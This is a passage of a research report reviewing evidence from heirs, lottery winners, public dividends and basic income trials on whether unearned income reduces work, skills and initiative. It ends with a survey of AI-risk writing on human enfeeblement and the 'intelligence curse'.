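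Hertog has proposed two ways to share oil money without tying it to a government job. In 2014 he suggested an unconditional cash grant for every adult citizen outside public employment, similar to Alaska's yearly payment to its residents. Citizens who took private jobs would keep the whole grant, so only the income effect would discourage them from working. His later plan for Bahrain would top up low private wages. He calculates that cutting the public payroll by 10 percent would free about 140 million dinars a year, enough to raise a private worker's monthly pay from 300 dinars to 500, still well below the typical government wage of 733. Saudi Arabia has paid cash to lower-income households since 2017, and Kuwait has its wage subsidy, but both governments still share oil wealth mainly through public employment.

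## Inheritances, lottery prizes and public dividends

Gulf citizens receive oil wealth mainly through state jobs, so their behaviour does not show what the money alone would do. Heirs and lottery winners receive money with no job attached and keep all of it if they work, so any reduction in their work is almost entirely an income effect.

### Carnegie's claim about heirs

Carnegie returned to the subject of heirs in 1891. Gladstone had praised his first essay on wealth but defended the custom of passing land and family businesses on to children. Carnegie replied in *The Gospel of Wealth* that a parent who leaves a son enormous wealth "generally deadens the talents and energies of the son". He thought he could prove this beyond dispute but offered only examples. When Gladstone pointed to Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, whose ancestor had held the same kind of office ten generations earlier,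 Carnegie answered that Salisbury was a younger son who had made his own way. Carnegie also approved of millionaires' sons who stayed out of business and gave their time to the community, which suggests that wealth had not deadened their energies.

The first serious test came a century later, when Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen (1993), in *The Carnegie Conjecture*, used American tax returns to follow people before and after they inherited. Donald Cox describes the results in IZA World of Labor's *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply*. Among single workers who inherited at least $150,000 in 1982 (about half a million dollars today), 18.2 percent had left the labour force two to three years later, compared with 4.6 percent of those who inherited less than $25,000. Carnegie was right about the direction of the effect, but more than four in five of those with the larger inheritances were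 still working or looking for work. Heirs who kept their jobs hardly reduced their hours. In another study that Cox reviews, a man who inherited $125,000 worked 14 fewer hours a year.

Studies of inheritances can underestimate or overestimate how much unearned money reduces work. People who expect to inherit may cut back on work years before the money arrives, and those who later received larger sums were indeed less likely to have jobs beforehand. Comparing their work just before and just after the death would miss that response. But a daughter may also give up her job to nurse a dying father, who then leaves her more, or parents may leave extra to a child who earns little. In these cases, the larger inheritance did not cause the low earnings.

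Looking at unexpected inheritances removes part of the problem, because people can't have planned for them. Among Americans nearing retirement, an unexpected inheritance of $125,000 raised the chance of retiring earlier than planned by 10.3 percentage points, while an expected one raised it by 4.3. But people with rich relatives differ from other people whether or not they expect to inherit.

### What lottery winners did

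Chance decides which lottery ticket wins, but people who buy more tickets win more often. Researchers therefore compare players who had the same chance of winning, or winners of large prizes with winners of small ones.

Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001), in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery between 1984 and 1988. Their sample contained 237 winners of prizes paid in 20 yearly instalments and 259 people who had won only small, one-off sums. They obtained official earnings records for six years before and after the win, and estimated that people earned about 11 cents less for each dollar of yearly prize money. Fewer than half of those they contacted replied, so the sample may not represent all winners.

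Swedish records are much better. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) combined data from a scratch-card game, a subscription lottery and a type of savings account that awarded prizes instead of interest. About half of all Swedes held such an account in the late 1980s, so account holders were less unusual than most gamblers. The study covered 249,278 people, according to *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Labor Supply?*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials.

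In the working paper that preceded it, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015) found that a prize of 1 million kronor (about $140,000) lowered the winner's total pre-tax earnings over the next ten years by about 80,000 kronor. Winners worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, and the share with a job fell by about 2 percentage points. They were no more likely than before to change employer or occupation. Winners' spouses also cut back, by about half as much.

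From these results, Cesarini and colleagues calculated a lifetime marginal propensity to earn, which is the change in a person's lifetime earnings for each extra unit of unearned income. Their estimates range from −0.17 for someone who wins at age 20 to −0.04 for someone who wins at 60. A 20-year-old who wins 1 million kronor would earn about 170,000 kronor less, after tax, over the rest of their life. That was about one year's disposable income for the median Swede in 2000, and the loss would be spread over a career of about 45 years. A 60-year-old who won the same amount would earn about 40,000 kronor less, mainly because they would have few working years left.

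These lifetime figures depend on a model, since nobody has followed a 20-year-old winner to retirement. In the longest records, people who had won before age 45 were earning about 2,500 kronor less a year, 20 years after the win, for every 100,000 kronor they had won. That is more than double the average fall in the first few years. Cesarini and colleagues put little weight on this because the data covered few winners for that long, but they call it a caveat to their general finding that the effects are modest.

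American winners cut their earnings more. Golosov and colleagues used tax records of state lottery wins from 1999 to 2016 and found that households earned about $2.30 a year less for every $100 they won. This is the same result as the drop of 50 cents per dollar of unearned income reported earlier, because a household that spreads $100 over its remaining years has about $4.60 of it to use each year and gives up half that amount in earnings.

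The Swedish figures of 4 to 17 cents count only the winner's after-tax earnings, which exaggerates the gap with the American figure of 50 cents. For whole households before tax, Swedish earnings fell by about 1.30 kronor a year per 100 kronor won, a little over half the American fall. Golosov and colleagues also found that earlier American studies had understated the response, and they warn against applying one country's estimate to another.

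In the American data, winning households in the top quarter by income cut their earnings by $3.10 a year per $100 won, compared with $1.30 in the bottom quarter. But the top quarter's earnings before the win were surely much more than 2.4 times the bottom quarter's, so poorer households probably gave up a larger share of their earnings for a prize of the same size. Lottery players may also differ from the people whom a public scheme would support. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that players tend to have higher incomes and a greater taste for risk.

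### From a prize to a living for life

Most prizes were far too small to test whether people would go on working if all their needs were met, so the small size of most of these effects does not show that they would. At 2 percent interest, a prize of 1 million kronor gives a 20-year-old about 29,000 kronor a year up to the age of 80, or roughly a sixth of the median disposable income. Replacing the whole median income would take a prize of about 5.9 million kronor, more than the largest lump sum in the Swedish scratch-card game. Most winners therefore still had to earn most of their living.

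Suppose that someone received an income for life equal to his or her earnings. If the measured ratios held at that scale, earnings would fall as follows:

| Estimate | Fall in earnings |
|---|---|
| Sweden, winner aged 60 | 4 percent |
| Massachusetts | 11 percent |
| Sweden, winner aged 20 | 17 percent |
| United States, 1999–2016 | about 50 percent |

The disagreement hardly matters for a small prize, but here it is the difference between a population that works almost as much as before and one that works half as much. The ratios are also unlikely to hold for payments this large. Forty-three of the Massachusetts winners received prizes averaging $160,000 a year, about nine times their previous average earnings of $17,300. At 11 cents per dollar, their earnings should have fallen by $17,600 a year, slightly more than they had been earning. Six years later, they still earned $6,800 a year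 on average.

So the ratio exaggerates the response to a very large income, but a low ratio can also accompany a large response. The share of these big winners with any earnings fell from 70 percent to 33 percent, while among people with only small prizes it fell from 69 to 57 percent as they grew older. If the big winners' earnings would otherwise have changed as the small winners' did, the prizes lowered their earnings by about $8,300 a year, which is only 5 cents for each dollar of prize money but nearly half of what they had earned. These 43 people are the closest that the lottery studies come to complete provision, but they are a very small group, and about a fifth were over 65 when they won.

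Age also matters because the average Swedish winner was nearly 49 and had learned a trade long before the money arrived. A child who grows up certain of an income decides how hard to study before any of the working years that these researchers measured. Lottery studies therefore offer some evidence about adults who stop using their skills, but almost none about people who never acquire them.

Winners also lived among people who still had to work, so their friends were busy on weekdays and their employers expected the usual hours. If everyone had the same secure income, a person who stopped working would have more people to spend time with and probably less pressure to justify it. But employers short of staff might offer higher wages or better jobs. A lottery that enriches one household in a town cannot show which effect would be stronger. Earnings records also do not show whether winners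 used their free time to learn an instrument or watch television, so they leave the second step of the five-step argument largely untested.

### Winners' children and grandchildren

The Swedish lotteries allow a test of whether parents' windfalls harm their children. In *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (2016), David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and two colleagues compared the children of people who won large prizes with the children of similar players who won little or nothing. They looked at school results and, for boys, at the tests of reasoning and character that the Swedish army gave conscripts. Parents' winnings had little or no effect on any of these, and the estimates were precise enough to exclude large effects in either direction.

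This result is reassuring, but the test was mild. Most winning parents kept their jobs and cut their hours only slightly, so their children still grew up in working households. Swedish schools are also free and funded largely equally, so extra money could not buy a much better education. The fourth step of the argument concerns children whose parents have lost a skill, but the winning parents had mostly kept theirs.

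An 1832 land lottery in the American state of Georgia allows researchers to follow families for much longer. The state was giving away land it was taking from the Cherokee people. Nearly every white man entered, and a little under one in five won a parcel worth about as much as a typical household's wealth. Winners did not have to farm the land and could sell it immediately. For *Shocking Behavior* (2016), Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie traced the winners' descendants in census records.

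Winners had slightly more children than other men but were no more likely to send them to school. As adults, their sons were no richer or more literate than the sons of men who had won nothing, and their grandchildren were no more likely to read or to attend school. The findings show neither a lasting benefit to later generations nor the damage that Carnegie predicted. Since the sons were no richer than other men, the windfall had evidently not become a lasting family income, so the case cannot show what happens to a family that lives on its rents for a century.

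### Heirs in charge of firms

Carnegie thought an inherited fortune did the most damage when a firm came with it. He blamed five of the seven serious business failures in a New York panic on fathers who had put unqualified sons in charge. We can't tell whether sons were worse than other managers without knowing how many firms run by sons survived the same panic.

*Inside the Family Firm* (2007), by Morten Bennedsen and three colleagues, compares family and outside successors using more than 5,000 changes of chief executive in Danish companies between 1994 and 2002. Comparing their firms' profits directly would mislead, because a family may be more willing to keep control when a firm is doing well, or unable to find an outsider when it is doing badly. The study therefore uses the sex of the departing chief's first child, which is related to who takes over. A family member took over in about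 39 percent of cases when that child was a boy and 29 percent when it was a girl, and the sex of a baby born decades earlier should not otherwise affect profits.

They found that appointing a family member as chief executive lowered a firm's yearly operating profit by at least 4% of the value of its assets. The drop was largest in fast-growing industries and those that employed highly skilled workers, where the chief executive's judgement probably matters most.

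Heirs may perform badly because they never worked hard enough to learn the business, or because the best candidate in one family is rarely the best in the country, which would be true even if inheritance had no effect on effort. Francisco Pérez-González's *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (2006) offers some evidence on which explanation is right. Among large American companies, those that appointed a relative generally did worse, but the poor performance was concentrated among heirs who had not attended a selective college. These heirs may have neglected their education because a job was waiting for them, or they may have had less ability to start with.

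Inheriting a job seems to do more harm than inheriting wealth. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen rated hundreds of manufacturers and found that family firms run by an eldest son tended to be badly managed, but family ownership alone was not linked to bad management. They suggested that a boy who expects to inherit the top post may study less. The Royal Navy officers' sons who outfought their colleagues were not guaranteed a post, since they still had to pass the lieutenants' examination.

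### Windfalls and new businesses

Money could also increase initiative by letting people act on plans they could not afford. A cook who cannot get a bank loan to open a restaurant, for example, could use an inheritance instead. IZA World of Labor reports that inheriting $100,000 raised an American employee's chance of becoming self-employed within about four years by 3.3 percentage points, from around 20 percent. Among people who already ran a business, those who inherited $150,000 more were slightly more likely to keep it going and had about 20 percent higher revenues.

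The money itself may not have caused this. People who will inherit only in the future are also more likely to start a business now, before they have the money. They may have learned from enterprising parents, or they may take more risks because they know they will inherit. In Swedish lotteries, where chance decided who got the money, Cesarini and colleagues found the opposite. A prize of 1 million kronor lowered the share of people with income from self-employment by 0.6 percentage points.

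Some businesses that depend on a windfall may also be weak. In *Ability or Finances as Constraints on Entrepreneurship?* (2012), Steffen Andersen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen studied Danes who inherited after a relative's sudden death. Firms that people started only once they had the money were less profitable and more likely to close than other new firms, which suggests that some of the banks' earlier refusals to lend were sensible.

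Windfalls probably do not make the average person more enterprising. The Swedish evidence suggests this, and it is stronger than the American evidence because it relies on random prizes. Windfalls may still help people held back by a lack of cash. In an early version of the Massachusetts study, Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (1999) found some evidence that people with no earnings before they won were more likely to work after a small prize. A few thousand dollars might pay for a car or a training course but would not be enough to live on.

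### Payments to whole populations

Since 1982 Alaska has paid an equal yearly dividend to nearly all its residents, including children, whether or not they work. The money comes from a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. People who move there can qualify after a full calendar year.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied the dividend in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Because every Alaskan received it, they could not compare recipients with other Alaskans. They instead compared Alaska after 1982 with a "synthetic" Alaska, an average of other states weighted to resemble the real one before that year. The share of people with jobs was no lower in Alaska than in the synthetic version, but the share in part-time work was 1.8 percentage points higher, an increase of 17 percent.

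Jones and Marinescu suggest that the dividend makes some people want to work less, but that Alaskans also spend it in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more staff. A lottery study would not detect this second effect. The effect is also less certain than the null result on employment, because Alaska's oil industry was booming when the dividend began and no combination of other states exactly matches that boom. In *Guaranteed Nonlabor Income and Labor Supply* (2018), Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn compared Alaskan households that received different amounts and found that larger payments reduced working hours. The two studies are compatible if people kept their jobs but worked somewhat fewer hours.

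The dividend is small. Vivalt and colleagues put it at $1,606 a person in 2019, or $6,424 for a family of four. Even if a typical family earned 50 cents less for each dollar it received, it would still have most of its earnings.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina pays its members much larger sums. Many of them descend from people who managed to stay in the mountains when the US government expelled most Cherokee in the 1830s, a few years after the Georgia lottery. The tribe opened a casino in 1997 and divided part of the profits equally among all its members. In the early years, each received about $4,000 a year, whether or not they worked.

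Researchers had been interviewing about 1,400 children in the area since 1993, roughly a quarter of them American Indian. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010), by Randall Akee and colleagues, used these interviews to compare Cherokee children who were still young when the payments began with older ones who had nearly left home. It used the non-Indian children to allow for other changes over the period. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21 and lowered the chance that a child had committed a minor crime at 16 or 17 by about 22 percent. Parents did not work noticeably less, and they seemed to supervise their children more closely.

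Among the public payments, this is the strongest evidence against the fourth step of the argument, because the income was permanent and the children got more schooling. But the tribe held each child's share in trust and released it at 18 to those who had finished high school, and at 21 to the rest. Teenagers therefore had a large financial reason to graduate, which the children of lottery winners did not have. The biggest gains were also in families that had been poor, much as with mothers' pensions and food stamps.

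Iran made the largest payments relative to people's incomes. In December 2010 the government cut its subsidies for fuel, electricity and bread, sharply raising their prices, and paid out the savings as 455,000 rials (about $45) a month for each member of a household. More than 70 million people, nearly the whole population, received the money, which at first equalled more than a quarter of the median household's income. Newspapers and politicians soon complained that it was making poor people lazy, especially in the countryside.

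Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei tested this complaint in *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2018), using surveys that followed the same households over the first two years. Families that got a larger share of their income from the cash did not reduce their work more than others, and women and self-employed men seem to have worked slightly more. The self-employed may have used the money to expand their businesses, since small businesses in Iran often struggle to borrow.

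Iranians also paid more for bread and heating from the month the cash arrived, and some families may have kept working because they were little better off overall. The government left the payment at 455,000 rials while prices more than doubled over the next four years, so workers had good reason not to give up a job and rely on it.

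## Basic income trials, 2017 to 2026

Iran paid almost everyone at once, so researchers could not compare recipients with similar Iranians who were not paid. Basic income trials allow that comparison by paying a regular, unconditional sum to people chosen at random. Unlike families in the 1968–82 experiments, recipients keep the whole payment if they earn more, so in most of these trials any fall in work is an income effect.

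Some of the interest in basic income trials came from people who expected AI to replace many workers. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, note that Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, called in 2016 for small trials before any national scheme. He later helped fund one of the largest and most careful trials.

### The OpenResearch trial

From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations in Texas and Illinois paid 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month and another 2,000 adults $50 a month. The participants were between 21 and 40, and their households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent. OpenResearch, the organisation behind the study, collected data on them from employers' reports to the state, interviews and a phone app in which they recorded whole days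 hour by hour. After two and a half years, 96 percent answered the main survey.

In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the larger payment lowered the share of people with jobs by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week, and their partners cut back by about as much. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,800 a year lower than it would have been without them. Households earned about 28 cents less for each dollar they received, compared with 50 cents less among American lottery winners.

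The estimate of a 4.1 percentage point fall in employment combines surveys with employers' reports. Surveys alone show a fall of 2.3 points, and employers' reports alone show a fall of 6.6. Employers' reports miss some contract and casual work, but recipients did not seem to be moving into such work.

The fall in hours probably came from a few people who stopped working rather than from everyone working slightly less. If four in every hundred recipients gave up 32-hour jobs and the rest changed nothing, average hours would fall by about 1.3 a week, which is what the main survey found. Vivalt and colleagues also think that most of the response came from people who had no job at all, partly because many low-paid jobs offer little choice of hours. Most recipients therefore kept the practice their jobs gave them, but a small group lost nearly all of it.

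The employment gap widened during the trial, then began to narrow as the last payment approached and recipients looked harder for work. After the payments ended, the gap was smaller still and no longer statistically significant. Most of those who stopped working during the three years of support were evidently still able to return, although the remaining gap was not trivial.

The time diaries bear on the second step of the five-step argument, that nothing demanding replaces work. Leisure took up more of the freed time than anything else, but that estimate is uncertain because the increase in social leisure was only marginally significant and the increase in solitary leisure was not significant. The evidence about what people did not do is firmer, since Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small average increases in time spent on self-improvement, childcare, exercise or looking for work.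 They also found no significant rise in degrees earned. Recipients in their twenties may have studied slightly more, but older recipients, if anything, studied slightly less.

This is better evidence for the second step than the earlier American experiments produced. It is still incomplete, because the diaries classified leisure by whether people had company, not by how difficult the activity was. Practising the violin alone and watching television alone would both count as solitary leisure.

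The payment made recipients more interested in enterprise but made little difference to what they did. They were more willing to take financial risks and more likely to say that they had an idea for a business or would start one within five years. But they were about as likely as the control group to have started one. The trial could have missed an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points, and the gap between the groups was growing in the third year. The businesses people started were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine in an apartment block.

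Supporters of basic income have also hoped that security would let people wait for a better job. Recipients did wait longer: their spells out of work lasted an average of 0.8 months more than the control group's 7.8 months. They were more likely to apply for at least one job but applied for fewer jobs overall. The jobs they got were no better on any of dozens of measures, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out a wage increase of more than 58 cents an hour.

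Two smaller findings are more worrying. Recipients in their twenties and those without a university degree, who still have much to learn on the job, seem to have cut their work most. Recipients were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a health problem or disability that limited the work they could do, although the difference had faded by the last survey. More visits to doctors could explain the increase, or people without jobs may have come to describe themselves differently. Similarly, families in Seattle and Denver applied for disability benefits more often decades after their income guarantee ended.

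### What recipients thought of work

The payments in this trial slightly raised the value recipients placed on work, whereas they should have lowered it if unearned income creates a rentier mentality. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports a 2 percent rise in an index of this value, based on questions from the World Values Survey. Recipients were also more likely to support work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The academic paper on these attitudes, *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), reports only "some evidence" for the change.

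A mother of four in Illinois, whom the researchers call Kenzie, was living with her parents when the trial began and earning money by painting murals and customising tennis shoes. She used some of the payments to study for an insurance licence and later found a formal job. In interviews, she credited the money, but she also thought it had worked because she was a hard worker and would have done nothing for people who were not trying. Other recipients made the same distinction between themselves and people who would waste the cash.

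OpenResearch concludes that people worked less because they had more choice, not because they valued work less. The survey answers are consistent with that. The interviews are less useful, since Kenzie and others like her went from unemployment into jobs, while the fall in work came from people who left jobs or stayed out of work longer. People can also praise work while avoiding it, as in the Saudi surveys. The finding does count against the idea that people given free money for three years quickly come to despise work.

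### The other American pilots

Corinth and Mayhew counted 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and together paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 both assigned the payments at random and published results on employment. Across those 30, the average effect was a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the share of people with jobs, but the median was a fall of 0.5 points. The effects ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20.

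Most of that spread is probably noise. The typical trial had about 151 recipients and 175 people in its control group. If about half of each group would normally have jobs, chance alone can produce a difference of up to 11 percentage points, so a trial of that size cannot distinguish a fall of 4 points from a rise of 4. In the 26 trials where Corinth and Mayhew could calculate dropout, an average of 37 percent of participants were also missing from the results. If people who lost their jobs were harder to reach in one group than in the other, the comparison would be biased.

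Four trials had at least 500 recipients, and their average effect was a fall of 3.2 points:

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Change in share with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | $1,000 a month for a year | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | up to $400 a month for about nine months | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | $1,000 a month for three years | −4.1 points |
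| Compton, California | 695 | about $450 a month for two years | −5 points |

The Los Angeles trial lost 55 percent of its original sample, so its result deserves less weight than its size alone would justify. The four large trials also don't determine the overall average. Weighting all 30 results in the review by number of recipients gives a fall in employment of only about 0.4 points, because a few medium-sized trials reported big increases. In Rochester, New York, for example, employment rose by 11.8 points among 351 recipients, which is hard to attribute to chance.

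The review comes from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, which calls itself nonpartisan. Corinth and Mayhew publish the favourable results alongside the others. They advise caution about the pilots in general but do not use their figures to condemn basic income.

Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, a coalition that promotes and helps to fund pilots, announced in May 2025 that 20 studies showed increased employment and better financial stability. It argues that cash helps people into work by paying for childcare, transport and other costs of holding a job. This may well happen in some places, but OpenResearch asked recipients about such obstacles and found no significant reduction in them. The OpenResearch study had a low dropout rate and used employers' records, so its estimate of a moderate fall is the best single guide to how $1,000 a month affects work in the United States.

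### Germany

A German trial paid €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, with money from private donors. More than two million people applied. The researchers chose 107 recipients and a control group of 1,580, all aged 21 to 40, living alone at the start and on modest incomes. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, used social security records for employment and surveys for activities that those records leave out:

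| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share with jobs | −0.3 points |
| Weekly hours | −1.3 |
| Share in training or education | +2.6 points |
| Share self-employed | +0.3 points |

None of these effects is statistically significant. Hours also fell only relative to the control group. Recipients were working 1.4 hours a week more than before the trial, and the control group 2.8 hours more. Some recipients seem to have moved from full-time to part-time jobs, and they sent about a third fewer job applications. They may have been more content with their jobs, or less inclined to look for better ones.

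Campaigners welcomed the result. In *Debunking the Social Hammock Myth*, an interview published by the European basic income network UBIE, the researcher Jürgen Schupp said that recipients had neither withdrawn from the labour market nor significantly reduced their hours. The estimated effect on employment is close to zero, but with only 107 recipients, the trial could have missed a fall of up to about 5 points, so it does not contradict the American fall of 4.1 points. The change in hours is almost the same in both countries.

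The two trials differ much more on well-being. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, updated March 2026) found that German recipients had better mental health, a stronger sense of purpose and more satisfaction with life. Nearly all the gain remained 18 months after the last payment. In the American trial, well-being improved in the first year and then fell to the control group's level. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that German recipients had sole control of the money, while American recipients usually shared it with a household of about three. Germany's health insurance and stronger safety net may also have helped.

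German recipients also spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends, slept longer, and felt freer to decide how to live. These changes are good for people, but feeling freer is different from starting something difficult. *Basic Income Pilot Project*, the trial page of the research institute DIW Berlin, lists both German papers as still under peer review.

### Finland and Kenya

Finland's trial mainly tested the substitution effect. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in place of a basic unemployment benefit of about the same size. Their income stayed about the same if they didn't work, but they kept the payment if they found a job, and they no longer had to prove that they were looking for one. Participation was compulsory, so the recipients were not self-selected.

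In *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022), Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen calculated that the change cut the effective tax on taking a full-time job by 23 percentage points, but the number of days people worked in the first year hardly changed. Recipients worked about six days more than the control group in the second year, but the government had meanwhile tightened the benefit rules, which affected the control group more. Most recipients kept using employment services although they no longer faced a penalty for staying away. Dropping the conditions therefore did little harm, and the much better reward for working had little effect, perhaps because many of these people lacked the skills or health that employers wanted.

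The longest trial is in rural Kenya, where in 2018 the charity GiveDirectly began paying every adult in 44 villages about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. In 80 other villages it paid the same amount for two years, in 71 it gave two years' worth at once, and 100 villages received nothing. *Universal Basic Income* (2023), by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, reports the results after about two years. Total work had not fallen, but people had shifted from wage work to self-employment. There were more businesses and revenues were higher, mostly outside farming.

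By then, villagers in the long-term and two-year groups had received the same amount, but businesses expanded more among those promised 12 years of payments. Many of those villagers pooled their money in savings clubs, where members take turns receiving the whole pot, and this gave them enough to buy stock or equipment. The promise of a secure income thus increased initiative, contrary to the five-step argument. But these villagers were poor and short of capital, and 75 cents a day still left them needing to earn a living.

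### What temporary trials leave open

None of these payments met all of people's needs permanently. By the later surveys, households in the OpenResearch control group had an average income of $48,200, so $12,000 a year was about a quarter of that. Recipients also knew when the payments would end, which gave them a reason to keep jobs they might have left if the money were permanent. It also gave some of them a reason to stop working for a while, because three years of payments offered a rare chance to study or stay at home with a baby. A temporary trial could therefore understate or overstate the effect of a permanent income.

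Economists often estimate the effects of permanent income from those of temporary payments by assuming that people spread a windfall over their whole lives. On that assumption, OpenResearch recipients should have saved about 90 percent of the money and spent about $95 a month more than the control group. They spent nearly all of it as it arrived, so this method does not work for them. The Kenyan comparison of two-year and 12-year payments is more direct, but it covers only the early years, in villages where few people could afford to stop working.

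Like the lottery studies, the American trials also leave out changes in norms, because almost everyone a recipient knew still had to work. Corinth and Mayhew point out that a permanent payment to everyone would be more likely to change what people expect of one another and how much education and training they seek. Pandemic aid and then high inflation also affected all the American pilots. Only in the Kenyan villages did neighbours all receive the money together. Work did not fall there in the first two years, but that may be too short a time for villagers to change their view of young men who don't work.

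The trials provide the least evidence about childhood. The youngest OpenResearch participants were 21 and had finished school before the first payment. More than half had children at home, but a child who was five in November 2020 was eight when the payments stopped. Vivalt and colleagues mention companion research that found no substantial improvement in the children's education. Most participants have agreed to let researchers consult their official records, and the researchers asked for 30 years of access. Those records could eventually show a late fall in earnings like the one in Seattle and Denver, but they will not show how hard children study if they grow up certain that they will never need a job.

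## How writers on AI have used these cases

In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on controlling advanced AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered what would happen to human learning if machines did all the work. He warned of "enfeeblement", in which humanity loses the ability to run its own affairs because it relies on machines. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) quotes his image of people becoming passengers on "a cruise ship run by machines".

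### Enfeeblement

Stuart Russell explained his reasoning soon after the book came out, in the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years for everyone who has ever lived. He thinks they did this because they had to, and that grades and Nobel prizes developed to reward learning that society needed anyway. If machines remove the need, he thinks the whole system could decay quickly unless people act to save it.

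This argument is about schools and people never acquiring skills, so it mainly concerns the third and fourth steps of the five-step argument. The lottery studies could not test the situation it describes, because winners' children went to schools that still expected them to need jobs. But he illustrated it with fiction, E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and people pass the time giving and hearing lectures.

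*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, listed human enfeeblement as a distinct type of risk, in which help or interference from AI makes people physically or mentally weaker. Critch and Krueger feared that a weakened population would mismanage dangerous technologies it had inherited. They proposed tracking literacy, numeracy, attention span and working memory to detect any decline. Such records would have settled many of the historical disputes, in which nobody had measured people's skills before the provision began.

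*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that people could become enfeebled even if governments provide for those who lose their jobs to AI. People may hand over more and more tasks because it is convenient. They then have little reason to learn, and eventually they no longer know enough to take the tasks back. In an accompanying story, people also lose social skills because AI companions never require them to compromise. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to the film *WALL-E*. They describe how people could lose skills and fail to recover them, but give no evidence that people would find nothing demanding to do instead.

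Surveys of AI risk now routinely include enfeeblement. *The AI risk repository* (2024) lists people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" in its category for loss of human agency. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that people who rely on AI for financial or career decisions may lose the ability to recognise bad advice. This would make recovery harder, since people who can't tell that a system is failing them have no reason to relearn the skills it replaced.

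In February 2026 Stuart Russell put the warning more strongly. According to The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026), he said that taking over all of a person's cognitive functions makes them "less than a human being", and that young people were pushing back. If so, some of them may keep learning out of pride or interest, as Darwin did, without any practical need to.

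Rousse worries that AI systems that settle every choice will take away people's practice at caring about things, which he considers a greater danger than the loss of know-how. By caring he means being drawn to something unplanned, putting a vague unease into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and making and keeping promises. He treats these as skills that fade with disuse, and they are close to what this report calls initiative. He argues from philosophy and from examples such as dating apps, and does not measure whether people who rely on such systems start fewer things.

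In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether life without necessary work could still be good if the machines work well and everyone benefits. Some leisured people have lived well without jobs, which is part of an answer, but an aristocrat who wanted to play the piano still had to practise. Bostrom also considers a future that no leisured class has experienced, in which technology could give people such skills directly and machines could even raise children better than parents do. He is fairly hopeful, because people could still enjoy themselves, set themselves artificial goals, as players of games do, and keep up traditions that require a person to take part. On this view, people might lose most of their useful competence and still live well, as long as the machines never stopped providing for them.

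### The intelligence curse

The writers on enfeeblement made little use of the oil states. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine put them at the centre of *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments than their other wealth would suggest. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people's work brings in taxes and profits, and because people can vote or rebel.
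2. AI does the work more cheaply, so the revenue comes from AI.
3. Wages, schools and public services no longer bring a return, so governments and companies cut them.
4. People lose the income and bargaining power that they would need to reverse the cuts.

Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the tax the child later pays by $300,000. Ignoring interest, the government gains $150,000, even if its ministers care nothing for the child. If AI does most of the work and the extra tax falls to $30,000, the government loses $120,000 on each pupil. Parents may still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine point out that this preference doesn't give the government a reason to pay for them.

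Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil. An oil state still needs some of its people as officials and soldiers, and it has a reason to prepare them for when the oil runs out. AI could replace the officials and soldiers too, and it does not run out. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. But they also put Norway's share from oil at about 30 percent, so a government's sources of revenue alone do not determine how it treats people.

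Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives, but they think incentives usually win in the long run. One of their examples is ancient metalworking. Bronze was so scarce that rulers could equip only a small elite with it, and that elite dominated. Ironworking later let rulers arm much larger armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

### The provider's incentives and the recipient's effort

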